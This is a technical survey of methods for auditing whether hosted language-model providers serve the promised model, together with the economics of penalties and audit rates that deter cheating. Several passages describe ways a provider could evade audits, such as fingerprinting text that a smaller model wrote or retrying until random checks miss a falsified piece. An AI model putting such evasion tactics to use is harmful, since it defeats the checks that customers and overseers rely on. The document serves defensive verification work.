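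A real audit would be somewhat harder than these results suggest. For each violation, the experimenters trained a classifier on examples of that violation, whereas an auditor doesn't know in advance what a provider has changed. The best cutoff $\Delta_{\max}$ also depended on the violation, and a good choice could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. An auditor who chooses a poor cutoff may need several times as many tokens as the experiments did.

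### Audits at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the formula has no noise term, so the server must pick the token with the highest logit. The score becomes $\ell_{\hat{t}} - \ell_{t^*}$, and the auditor needs no seed. For an open-weight model, anyone can send a provider prompts at temperature zero and replay the answers without further help from the provider.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked outputs from five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts and scored about 500,000 tokens of output. For comparison, they scored their own copies of the model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and one with an 8-bit KV cache.

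- Groq's score fell between the 16-bit copy and the copy with an 8-bit cache. Groq advertised something close to 16-bit, so this fits.
- SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit version, and its score was close to that of the 8-bit copy.
- Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt (the standing instructions in front of the customer's text), which probably explains much of the difference.

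The study by Karvonen and colleagues shows that a score means little without a full specification. They didn't separate the effect of the prompt format from other causes, so the study doesn't show that any of the three providers ran a worse model. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow were the most useful, because a low score is hard to get by accident.

With the public software package *token-difr*, this kind of audit typically costs less than two cents and doesn't require the user to have a GPU. The package sends 100 prompts to a provider through OpenRouter and collects up to 200 tokens for each. It then sends the completed texts to a second provider, Fireworks, which returns the probability of every token. With 20,000 tokens, the match rate varies by only about 0.1 percentage points between runs.

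Interpreting the match rate is harder. According to the package's documentation, most providers score above 95%, and a different model typically lowers the rate by 20 points or more. Reducing numerical precision from 16 to 8 bits lowers it by 1 to 3 points, but so does converting the text back into tokens, because the same text can be tokenized in more than one way. A different system prompt lowers it by 5 to 20 points. The documentation therefore gives no universal threshold and advises users to compare several providers of the same model. It also warns that Fireworks could be wrong and suggests checking it against the lab's own API or a local copy.

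Audits at temperature zero rely on test requests and leave out most production requests, which usually involve some randomness. A provider could treat the two kinds of request differently. An auditor can check any logged request only if the provider shares the seed.

### Tests that work without a seed

If the auditor has a logged answer but no seed, it can still calculate how probable the answer was. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p(t^*)$ over all tokens, where $p(t^*)$ is the probability that the trusted copy gives to the served token. Computing it takes a single forward pass, the same as Token-DiFR.

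Cross-entropy is less sensitive than Token-DiFR because it ignores the draw. In the three-token example, the wrong token, A, scores 0.55 and the right one, B, scores 1.05, so the quantized model looks better than the honest one. Over many tokens, the honest model does score better on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the honest reference averaged 0.50 and the 4-bit version 0.56, but the standard deviation for single tokens was over 0.9, so detecting such a small gap reliably takes a lot of text. With Token-DiFR, the averages were about 0.00 and 0.04, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.21. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that cross-entropy needs 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantization.

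Average cross-entropy also depends on the subject, since a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones. A provider can manipulate it too. When the experimenters slightly lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model, cross-entropy detected the model little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected it. On mixed hardware, however, Token-DiFR's average missed a temperature of 1.1, but cross-entropy detected it because a higher temperature directly produces more improbable words. Cross-entropy is therefore a useful second check even for an auditor who has the seed.

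Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take a different approach, which needs only the provider's text and a local copy of the model. The auditor sends a prompt to the provider once and to its own copy 100 times. It gives each of the 101 answers a score based on rank: a token has rank 1 if the local copy considers it the likeliest at that position, rank 2 if it is the second likeliest, and so on, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks. Then it works out where the provider's answer falls among its own:

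$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j : s_i > s_{ij}\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_i = s_{ij}\}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the provider's answer to prompt $i$, the $s_{ij}$ are the scores of the auditor's $m = 100$ answers, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the provider and the auditor run the same model, the provider's answer is equally likely to have any rank among the auditor's answers, so over many prompts the values of $r_i$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the values bunch together, the models differ.

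With 100 ordinary user prompts, the auditor makes only 100 paid requests, which a provider would find hard to tell from normal traffic. But the auditor also has to generate 10,000 answers of its own. Zhu and colleagues limited these to 30 tokens each, for a total of up to 300,000 tokens.

One test was tried on simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a quantized model. Its detection rate, averaged over all these shares, was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three small models. For 8-bit versions, it was 0.13 for Llama and 0.049 for both Gemma and Mistral. The test flags honest providers up to 5% of the time, so a rate of 0.049 means it detected nothing. Token-DiFR can find changes of this size within a few thousand tokens if it has the seed.

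On real services, the rank-based test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, but in only 9% when Zhu and colleagues ran the model themselves on a different GPU. It was also less easily misled by formatting than the distribution test that Gao and colleagues used. Their test flagged Mistral-7B at Hugging Face in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of its answers, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. Like any test of a distribution, the rank-based test describes the service during the audit and can't show whether a particular earlier answer was genuine.

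### Fingerprints from inside the model

The tokens are only a coarse record of what happened on the server, because two models can have quite different logits and still pick the same token. An auditor can learn much more from the activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, but these take up a lot of space. Storing just the last layer's activations for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each to Llama-3.1-70B would take 6.7 terabytes.

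*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduced this storage by a factor of about 1,000. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the last layer's activations and keeps only the 128 largest values. Large values are the most reliable to compare because rounding mainly affects small values, which often result from two nearly equal numbers cancelling out. The provider also has to record each value's position in the layer, which would take more space than the value itself. It therefore calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, and stores only the coefficients. These take two bytes each and account for 256 of the 258 bytes that TOPLOC needs per 32 tokens.

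To check an answer, the auditor runs the model over the text and finds its own 128 largest values. It then looks up their positions in the provider's polynomial and checks whether the values agree within set limits. Ong and colleagues write that this can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, a much larger speedup than Karvonen and colleagues estimate for the same kind of replay.

In tests with 2,000 prompts, TOPLOC accepted every honest answer and rejected every answer from a different model. It also detected hidden instructions, such as one to always praise tacos, and accepted honest answers when the provider and the auditor used different GPUs. The model changes and hidden instructions were fairly large deviations, though. The 8-bit and 16-bit versions differed so little that Ong and colleagues doubt TOPLOC could reliably separate them on mixed hardware, and they didn't test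 a compressed KV cache.

Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, is simpler. The provider and the auditor use a shared seed to generate a random matrix $P$ that shrinks a vector of several thousand activations, $a$, to a handful of numbers. The provider stores $Pa$, the auditor computes $P\hat{a}$ from its own activations $\hat{a}$, and the score is the distance between them:

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert_2$$

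An auditor can compare short random projections of the activations instead of the full activations because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections roughly preserve distances. If the original activations were far apart, their projections almost certainly are too.

Activation-DiFR needs little text. It detected 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens, and with four tokens the AUC was 1.000 even at the strict false positive rate. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took about 16 tokens, compared with up to 10,000 for Token-DiFR. The fingerprints were also smaller than TOPLOC's. Detecting an 8-bit cache on Llama-3.1-8B with an AUC of 0.999 required the provider to store 0.31 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 0.63 with TOPLOC. In the hardest case, with Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 and the auditor on an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and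 TOPLOC needed 32.

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a third kind of fingerprint, made of log probabilities, which serving software can already return. The provider saves the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which takes 25 to 31 bytes per token, and the auditor recomputes a random sample of positions. In the company's own tests, the method accepted Llama-3.2-3B on two types of GPU and rejected both an 8-bit version and a smaller model.

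All these fingerprints show that the promised model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could write the answer with a small model, run the large one over it once and save a valid fingerprint. LOGIC would catch this only if the provider reported the small model's probabilities instead of the large model's. Singh argues that LOGIC prevents the substitution because it samples positions in the answer, and that TOPLOC doesn't because it checks only the prompt, but TOPLOC covers the answer too. Token-DiFR is harder to fool in this way, since the small model would also have to pick the tokens that the large model and the seed require.

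| Method | What the provider supplies | The auditor's work | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The log and the seed | One forward pass per answer | The promised model and sampler would have chosen almost exactly these tokens |
| Cross-entropy | The log | One forward pass per answer | The text is about as probable as the model's usual output |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Answers to new prompts | 100 generated answers per prompt | The service currently behaves like the promised model |
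| TOPLOC | The log and about 8 bytes per token | One forward pass per answer | The promised model processed this text |
| Activation-DiFR | The log and roughly 0.1 to 30 bytes per token | One forward pass per answer | The promised model processed this text, with little room for lower precision |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Token-DiFR with Activation-DiFR when the stakes are high. Used alone, Token-DiFR doesn't require the provider to change its serving software or store anything beyond an ordinary log. It also works on old requests if someone kept the seed.

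### What an auditor needs to check any past answer

These methods first require the model's weights, in the exact version and precision that the provider promised. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a customer of a closed-weight model never has the weights, so outsiders can only use the methods on open-weight models. A lab can use the methods on its own servers.

The auditor must also know how the provider chooses tokens. Instead of using the Gumbel-Max trick, some programs give each token a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, draw a single random number and take the token whose share contains it. An auditor can replay this too, but needs a different score. vLLM's sampling code is public and only a few dozen lines long. Karvonen and colleagues would like providers of open-weight models to adopt a common standard.

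Speculative decoding is harder to check. To save time, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. This is legitimate, and the standard version leaves the probabilities of the text unchanged, but the server uses its random numbers differently depending on whether it accepts a token, replaces it or adds one at the end. The provider would therefore have to log which of the three happened for every token. Karvonen and colleagues sketch an audit for this but haven't tested it.

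For open-weight models, the seed is probably the biggest practical obstacle. *token-difr* only works at temperature zero because providers don't handle seeds in a standard way. The customer, or a rule the provider can't influence, should also fix the seed before the provider generates the answer. Otherwise a dishonest provider could try many seeds afterwards and report the one that fits best.

Finally, the log has to be complete and accurate. The auditor needs the sampling settings and the full prompt as the model received it, including any system prompt. It should get the answer as tokens, because converting text back into tokens can introduce mismatches. The provider has to log any fingerprints before it learns which answers the auditor will pick, or it could run the promised model on those answers alone. The logged answer also has to be the one the customer received, which only the customer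 can confirm.

A more detailed log could make the statistics unnecessary. Cankaya ran a range of open-weight models with ordinary software and found that repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results if five things stayed the same: the type of GPU, the weights, the software versions, the way the work was divided among GPUs, and the batch size. The first four rarely change while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one number per forward pass, or slightly more if the server mixes new prompts with answers in progress. Because Cankaya's approach records what the ordinary software did, it doesn't need the slower software that Thinking Machines used to make outputs repeatable.

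With such a log, the auditor doesn't need a threshold, because an honest replay matches exactly and any difference means that part of the log is wrong. But the auditor must have the same type of GPU or a program that imitates it. Cankaya wrote such a program that runs on ordinary processors. For an attention block of Qwen3-4B, one of the model's main components, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

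Cankaya tested this on rented GPUs, not on a busy commercial service. The imitation program covers only NVIDIA chips and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the one model tested that gave different results each time, because the routine that unpacked its 4-bit weights added numbers in whatever order they arrived. A provider that uses such a routine can't offer exact replay, so its auditor would have to use a statistical test instead.

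## How much auditing and how large a penalty make honesty pay?

An auditor who can test any past answer still has to decide how many to test and how large a penalty to impose for a failed test. A provider that cares only about profit compares the money it saves by cheating with the penalty it can expect to pay. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of thinking about crime to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker.

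### The condition for a single request

Let $g$ be what the provider gains by cheating on one request, $a$ the audit rate, $p$ the detection probability and $F$ the penalty. The provider gains $g$ for certain and pays $F$ with probability $ap$, so cheating loses money if

$$a\,p\,F > g$$

Suppose a provider charges 3.5 cents for a request and could save 2 cents by using a cheaper model. If the auditor checks 1% of requests and detects 90% of the dishonest answers it checks, the provider pays the penalty for 0.9% of its dishonest answers. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty has to be above $2.22, or 111 times the saving. If the auditor checks 10% of requests, the penalty has to be above about 22 cents.

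The auditor usually doesn't know how much the provider saves by cheating. *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (Nix and Kantarcioglu, 2012), a study of database queries run on rented servers, suggests using the price as an upper limit on the savings. A provider can't save more than the honest answer costs to produce, and it wouldn't normally sell the answer for less than that. In the example, using the price raises the penalty to $3.89. The limit fails when the servers are full, because a cheaper model then also lets the provider serve customers it would otherwise turn away.

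The penalty has to be much larger if each check covers only a small part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) splits the work of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces. The auditor always checks the two pieces at the ends and picks three of the other 161 at random. If the provider falsifies one of those 161, the auditor has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of checking it. To deter this, the penalty must exceed 53.7 times the gain from cheating if the auditor checks every request, and 537 times if it checks one request in ten. With 20 random pieces instead of three, the penalty must exceed about 8 and 80 times the gain, respectively.

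Lim and Yong present the figures as illustrations. Falsifying a single piece saves very little money, so 537 times the gain could still be a small sum. A provider that replaced a large part of the model would have to falsify many pieces. If eight pieces were false, 20 random checks would have a 66% chance of detecting the falsification.

In these examples, the provider keeps its gain even when the auditor catches it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, assume instead that the provider loses the gain on detection. If $P$ is the overall chance of detection, including the chance that the auditor checks at all, cheating loses money if

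$$(1-P)\,g < P F, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{F}{g} > \frac{1-P}{P}$$

The paper is about fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on a customer's data. In its example, training has 200 steps and the auditor checks ten at random.

| Invalid steps | Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the provider loses the gain | Penalty needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 times the gain | 20 times |
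| 5 | 22.8% | 3.38 times | 4.38 times |
| 10 | 40.9% | 1.45 times | 2.45 times |

The difference is always 1, because losing the gain is itself a penalty of size $g$. It matters when detection is likely, but hardly at all when detection is rare.

A refund works in a similar way. In a contract that Nix and Kantarcioglu propose, a provider that cheats and fails an audit returns the fee $r$, pays a fine $F$ and covers the cost of the audit $k$. The lowest audit rate that deters cheating is

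$$a = \frac{g}{p\,(F + r + k)}$$

In the 3.5-cent example, with an audit that costs 1 cent, the auditor would have to check 49% of requests if there were no fine. A fine of $1 lowers this to 2.1%, and a fine of $10 lowers it to 0.2%. In principle, a large enough fine makes the audit rate as low as the customer likes. Economists call a contract with such a fine a "boiling-in-oil" contract.

Real fines are smaller. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that China's export control authority charges five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export, and that Virginia charges drivers the unpaid toll plus up to $100. A fine of ten times the gain deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above roughly 10%. For a $2 toll, the maximum $100 fee is 50 times the gain, so a detection chance of about 2% is enough.

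This analysis covers one request at a time. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) derives a similar condition for a single round and shows that meeting it doesn't guarantee honesty over many rounds.

### What false positives cost

An honest provider also pays the penalty whenever the auditor wrongly flags it. If $\phi$ is the false positive rate, honesty costs the provider $a\phi F$ per request on average, and the deterrence condition becomes

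$$a\,(p - \phi)\,F > g$$

Suppose the auditor sets the penalty just high enough to satisfy this. An honest provider then loses, on average per request,

$$a\,\phi\,F = g\,\frac{\phi}{p-\phi}$$

The audit rate and the penalty cancel out, so only the accuracy of the test matters. With a detection probability of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, an honest provider loses about 1% of what it could have gained by cheating, which is tolerable. But with the 7% detection probability and 5% false positive rate of Gao and colleagues' test for 8-bit versions, an honest provider would lose 2.5 times what it could have gained by cheating, and it would do better to leave the market.

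A second check can protect honest providers from being penalized by mistake. Nix and Kantarcioglu's auditor starts with a cheap test and does a full audit only if the answer fails. The provider pays a penalty only if the full audit confirms the violation, so an honest provider never pays one. For a hosted model, an exact replay could serve as the full audit. Repeating a statistical test is less reliable. If each test has a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, both will flag an honest provider only once in 10,000 times. But if an unusual type of GPU caused the first failure, the provider will probably fail the second test too.

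### Cheating on a fraction of the traffic

A provider can also cheat on some requests and answer the rest honestly. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes cheating on a small fraction of requests as the hard and economically relevant case, because the provider saves money while most of its responses stay the same.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, calculate how many audits it takes to catch such a provider. If it cheats on a fraction $q$ of requests, a random audit exposes it with probability $qp$, and $N$ audits all miss with probability $(1-qp)^N$. To bring this down to $\eta$, the auditor needs

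$$N = \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln(1 - qp)}$$

In their example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests, the test detects 1% of dishonest answers, and the auditor wants to be 95% sure of catching the provider, so $\eta$ is 5%. Dividing $\ln 0.05$ (−2.996) by $\ln 0.999$ (−0.0010005) gives about 3,000 audits. For 95% confidence, the number of audits needed is approximately $3/(qp)$.

| Share of requests on which the provider cheats | Audits needed if $p$ = 1% | Audits needed if $p$ = 40% |
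|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 6 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 74 |
| 1% | 29,956 | 748 |

These detection probabilities are close to the lowest that Guo and colleagues measured. Their test detected 1.3% to 10.3% of single responses from 8-bit versions of four models, and 42% to 99% of responses from smaller substitute models. The rates for 8-bit versions are low because the researchers chose strict thresholds, aiming for at most one false positive in 100,000 requests.

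Total traffic doesn't appear in the formula, so a service that answers a billion requests a day needs no more audits than one that answers a million. This helps an auditor who works for all customers, but a customer who sends 1,000 requests a month would also need 3,000 audits and can't reach that number alone.

If the provider pays a separate fine for each dishonest answer the auditor finds, cheating pays either on every request or on none, whatever fraction of requests the provider cheats on. But a customer may be able to impose only one penalty, such as ending the contract. Suppose a provider answers a million requests a day, saves 2 cents on each dishonest answer and faces 3,000 audits with a detection probability of 1%.

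| Share of requests on which the provider cheats | Daily gain | Chance of detection that day | Single penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | 26% | $772 |
| 10% | $2,000 | 95% | $2,105 |
| 100% | $20,000 | almost 100% | $20,000 |

A penalty of $2,500 would deter the provider from cheating on 1% or 10% of its requests, but not on all of them. Large-scale cheating is easier to detect than small-scale cheating but harder to deter with a fixed penalty, because once detection is nearly certain, each further dishonest answer adds to the provider's gain without increasing the penalty. With a billion requests a day, the penalties would have to be 1,000 times larger, but the number of audits would stay the same.

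### How many flags to tolerate

With 3,000 audits a day, even a very accurate test will eventually flag an honest provider. Guo and colleagues therefore propose that the auditor reject a provider only if it gets more than three flags in a day.

| Daily rule | Honest provider rejected | Provider that cheats on 10% of requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 3% of days | 95% of days |
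| At least four flags | Less than one day in 10 million | 35% of days |

The strict rule would wrongly reject an honest provider about 11 times a year. The lenient rule almost never does, and it still catches the cheater within three days on average. The cheater has about a two-in-a-million chance of going undetected for a whole month.

This works less well against a provider that cheats on only 1% of requests. Such a provider would collect four flags in a day only about once every 4,000 days, so it would probably go undetected for a whole year. The auditor could instead add up the flags over a longer period, such as 100 days, in which this provider would collect about 30 and an honest one about three.

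The false positive rate is the weak point of the calculation. Guo and colleagues tested only thousands of requests and saw no false positives, so they estimated the rate by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results. Even if none of 3,000 honest answers were flagged, the true rate could still be almost one in 1,000. At that rate, an honest provider would be flagged about as often as one that cheats on 10% of its requests.

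The estimate also depends heavily on the auditor's thresholds. For the model Qwen3-32B, looser thresholds raised the share of dishonest answers detected from 0.44% to 5.1%, but also raised the estimated false positive rate by a factor of 3,000, from two in 100 million to six in 100,000.

*API-TAIL* allows far more false alarms, counting an audit as valid if it flags each honest endpoint at most 10% of the time. An auditor who ran such a test every month could wrongly flag an honest provider about once a year. A flag from such a test may justify a closer look, but not an automatic fine.

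### What choosing afterwards adds

In many kinds of inspection, the inspected party can see when the inspector visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, for example to check that nobody is stealing nuclear material. Its formulas show what a provider could gain from seeing which days the auditor has already checked.

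In the smallest case, there are two days, one inspection and a provider that wants to cheat once. The provider gains $g$ if it cheats undetected and loses $8g$ if it is caught. If the inspector comes on the first day, the provider knows it can cheat safely on the second. The inspector's best plan is to come on the first day with a probability of only 10% and otherwise on the second. The provider can still expect to gain a tenth of $g$.

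Now suppose the auditor waits until both days are over and then checks one at random. If the provider cheated on one day, it gains $g$ half the time and loses $8g$ half the time, an average loss of $3.5g$. Cheating no longer pays, even though the auditor still makes only one check.

The provider must not be able to change its records after it learns what the auditor will check. In Lim and Yong's example, the auditor checks three random pieces out of 161. A provider that could see the selection in advance, and restart whenever it included the false piece, would need only 1.02 attempts on average to get a selection that misses it. Both their design and that of Xia and colleagues therefore require the provider to commit to its records before anyone draws the random sample.

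An auditor who picks from real customers' logged requests afterwards also doesn't need disguised test requests. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the auditor poses as a customer and asks for proof as soon as the response arrives, which works only if the provider can't tell test requests from real ones. If an auditor who picks from logs rarely checks long conversations, though, the provider can cheat on those, so the deterrence condition has to hold separately for every type of request that the provider can recognise.

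An auditor can also check a logged request for as long as someone keeps the log. If it checks a random 0.1% of the stored requests every week for a year, the chance that it checks a given request rises from 0.1% to 5%. With a perfect test, the penalty needed falls from 1,000 times the gain to about 20 times, but the auditor does 52 times as much work. The more valuable advantage of keeping the log is that the auditor can go back to a suspicious period after a complaint, or apply a better test developed after the provider served the answer. A provider deciding whether to cheat therefore has to consider future tests as well as current ones.

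A fine that comes a year later deters a provider less, especially one that may have closed by then. Keeping logs for later audits also takes up space, and Guo and colleagues suggest that providers delete theirs after a set period if nobody has asked for an audit.

### Why auditors slacken

So far, the audit rate has been fixed, but auditing costs money, so the auditor may change how often it audits. If the provider is honest, auditing wastes money, so the auditor stops. The provider can then cheat safely. Cheating makes auditing worthwhile again, and when audits resume, the provider goes back to being honest. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

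Neither side can settle on a single action, so the only equilibrium is one in which both choose at random. Agarwal and colleagues work it out for two AI models in training, one that answers questions and one that checks the answers. Applied to a provider and an auditor, their result is

$$h^* = \frac{R - k}{R + m}, \qquad a^* = \frac{g}{F}$$

Here $h^*$ is the share of honest answers and $a^*$ is the audit rate. $R$ is the auditor's reward for catching a dishonest answer, $k$ is the cost of an audit, and $m$ is the additional cost of auditing an honest answer, such as the cost of a dispute over a false alarm. $F$ is what the provider loses when an audit exposes a dishonest answer.

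The penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Suppose the auditor earns $10 for catching a cheat, an audit costs 10 cents and auditing an honest answer costs another 50 cents. The provider is then honest 94% of the time. If the penalty doubles, the auditor checks half as often and the provider is still honest 94% of the time. To make the provider more honest, someone would have to pay the auditor more for each catch or make audits cheaper. Agarwal and colleagues add that the equilibrium is generally unstable, so in practice the two sides may keep adjusting to each other in cycles without settling. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes a chance that the inspector misses a violation, and the only equilibrium still involves some cheating.

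Das and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about penalties. They study audits of people who apply for benefits or loans, and prove that higher penalties can only help the auditor. The results differ because Das and colleagues' auditor commits to its audit rates in advance and can't cut them later. Von Stengel shows that if an inspector publicly commits to the inspection rate it would have used anyway, the other party stops cheating for as long as inspections remain. An auditor of hosted models should therefore announce its audit rate and use a public source of random numbers to choose the requests, so that everyone can check whether it keeps to that rate.

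An auditor can also pretend to check, which *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) calls the verifier's dilemma. If the system works, nobody cheats, so when checking costs money, an auditor does best to report "success" without looking. But if no auditor looks, providers can cheat again without being caught.

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that accepts the result of a computation unless someone challenges it in time. In the paper's model, a check costs $c$, catching a false result earns the checker $R$ and missing one costs it $L$, so a rational checker stops checking once the share of false results falls below $c/(R+L)$. If a check costs 1 cent and $R+L$ is 10 dollars, that threshold is one false result in 1,000. To keep checkers working, *It Takes Two* (2024) proposes peer prediction, in which a checker's pay depends on how its reports compare with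 those of other checkers. The organiser can also insert answers it knows to be false and fine any checker that passes them.

### Who pays for the audits

A provider that can't predict which requests an auditor will check has to treat all its customers honestly. Each customer therefore benefits from audits that others pay for and has little reason to pay for its own. Fines can't fund the audits either, because if the audits deter cheating, there is nobody to fine.

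For open-weight models, replaying 1% of the traffic would add only about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing bill at the replay speeds that Karvonen and colleagues report. A marketplace, a large customer or the lab that trained the model could afford this.

The proofs that Guo and colleagues use for closed-weight models take much more computation. Producing a proof on an ordinary processor took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the response on a GPU, so proving 3,000 responses would take as long as generating 1.2 to 2.7 million. That is less than 0.3% of the daily generation time for a service with a billion requests a day, but more than all of it for a service with a million. The provider bears the cost in this design and would probably pass it on to its customers.

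### Rational providers, enforceable penalties and honest auditors

The calculations assume that the provider wants to make money and knows the risk it is taking. Guo and colleagues explicitly leave out a provider that would spend extra to serve a different model, for example because someone pays it to slip advertising or propaganda into the answers. A fine based on the savings in computing costs might not deter that provider. A fine also can't deter a provider from running a bug it doesn't know about, although it gives the provider a reason to look for bugs.

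Someone also has to be able to collect the penalty. Nix and Kantarcioglu rely on contracts that courts will enforce, which is reasonable for a large cloud company but less so for anonymous resellers like most of those that Zhang and colleagues traced. A fine also can't take more than a company owns, so a $1 million fine deters a provider with $10,000 no more than a $10,000 fine does. This limits how far a customer can replace audits with large penalties.

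According to Lim and Yong, the deterrence condition also fails if the provider controls the register of approved models, can influence the random selection, or can miss a deadline for producing evidence without consequences. An audit scheme therefore has to treat a refusal to answer as a violation, or a cheater would refuse. Xia and colleagues' system produced evidence of violations, but no money was at stake and they didn't measure whether it deterred anyone.

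Finally, the auditor has to be honest. Guo and colleagues assume that it is, and Xia and colleagues exclude collusion between provider and auditor. But a provider facing a $1 million fine would pay almost as much to bribe the auditor to ignore its cheating, so larger fines also make bribery more attractive. Agarwal and colleagues point to an old proposal from the economics of law enforcement to pay enforcers so well that collusion isn't worth the risk. Letting the auditor keep the fines would give it a reason to catch cheaters, but also to accuse honest providers.

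Replay makes false accusations easier to refute, because anyone with the log, the seed and the weights can repeat the test. A false "pass" is harder to notice, since nobody has a reason to dispute it. To catch false passes, the rules could require an auditor to publish the score of every answer it checks, and a second auditor could recompute a random sample of those scores.

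## Does the penalty still deter over a long series of requests?

Some networks require each provider to post a deposit, called a stake, and take part of it if the provider fails an audit, a penalty known as slashing. Because the network already holds the money, it can fine an anonymous provider without going to court.

The penalty can never take more than the deposit. If each fine is a percentage of what remains, a provider that keeps cheating pays less each time the auditor catches it but still saves the same amount on every request.

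### Networks that hold a deposit

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built on EigenLayer. EigenLayer supports restaking, in which people who have already deposited ether to secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge the same deposit as security for other services. The customer signs a request that fixes the software, the type of GPU, the sampling settings and the seed. The provider signs a receipt with fingerprints of the request and the answer, and publishes both texts in encrypted form.

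For a set period after a provider answers a request, anyone can ask for a check. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen nodes rerun the request, but they can't fine the provider. In a full challenge, a larger committee reruns it inside protected areas of their processors, which keep the text private. If fewer than two thirds of the committee get exactly the same bytes as the provider, the network slashes the provider's stake and pays part of it to the challenger and the committee.

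Alves and colleagues can compare outputs byte for byte because every node uses the same type of GPU and runs software that adds numbers in a fixed order. In their tests, 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs matched exactly, while no run on an A100 matched one on an H100. They argue that cheating isn't profitable if a challenge is likely enough, but they let the network's members vote on the audit rate and the share of the stake to slash.

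*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses publicly checkable random numbers to choose which machines answer a request and which check the answer. The checkers run the finished text through the model in a single pass. Each checker must commit to its results before it learns which of them it must reveal, so one that skipped the work can't copy another's answer. Providers that leave the network must wait to get their deposit back, so they can still lose it in a late dispute.

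A rejected provider can appeal once to a larger group of checkers. In the paper's example, an accepted provider earns 6 units and a rejected one loses 2. A provider that appeals earns 6 units if it wins and loses 10 in total if it doesn't. Appealing therefore makes sense only if the provider has a better than even chance of winning, which honest providers should have and dishonest ones shouldn't. Wang and colleagues tested a prototype on ten machines with a local test blockchain, so no real money was at stake.

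A third network, Sertn, sends each task only to providers whose stake is large enough for the task's value and risk, according to EigenCloud's *AI Beyond the Black Box*. *Proof of Sampling* (2024), an earlier design for such networks, uses random checks, and its only pure-strategy equilibrium is one in which rational participants are honest.

### How repeated fines shrink the deposit

Shang, Yu and Chen, in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study what happens when the same deposit has to cover many rounds. Let $S_0$ be the initial stake, $f$ the fraction that the network removes after a failed audit, $a$ the audit rate and $g$ the saving from cheating once. They assume that an audit always detects cheating. The fine is then $fS_0$, and the condition for a single request becomes

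$$a f S_0 \ge g$$

Now suppose the provider cheats in every round. With probability $a$ the auditor checks it and the stake shrinks to $(1-f)$ of its size. Otherwise the stake stays the same. On average, the stake is therefore multiplied by $(1-a) + a(1-f) = 1-af$ in each round, and after $t$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[S_t] = S_0\,(1-af)^t$$

With an audit rate of 1% and a slashing fraction of 20%, the expected stake falls by 0.2% per round. After about 350 rounds half of it is gone, so the expected fine for cheating has also halved, but the saving $g$ hasn't changed.

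To add up savings and fines over time, Shang and colleagues use a discount factor $\beta$, the weight that the provider gives to the next round compared with this one. It mostly reflects the chance that the provider will still be in the network. A factor of 0.95 means a chance of roughly 5% of leaving in each round, or about 20 rounds in total. The savings add up to $g/(1-\beta)$ and the expected fines to $afS_0/(1-\beta(1-af))$. Cheating in every round doesn't pay if the fines are at least as large as the savings, which gives

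$$a f S_0 \ge g\left(1 + \frac{\beta a f}{1-\beta}\right)$$

For $\beta = 0.95$, $a = 0.01$ and $f = 0.2$, the second term in the brackets is $0.0019/0.05 = 0.038$, so the expected penalty has to be 3.8% higher than the one-request condition requires.

Dividing both sides by $af$ makes the reason clearer:

$$S_0 \ge \frac{g}{af} + \frac{\beta g}{1-\beta}$$

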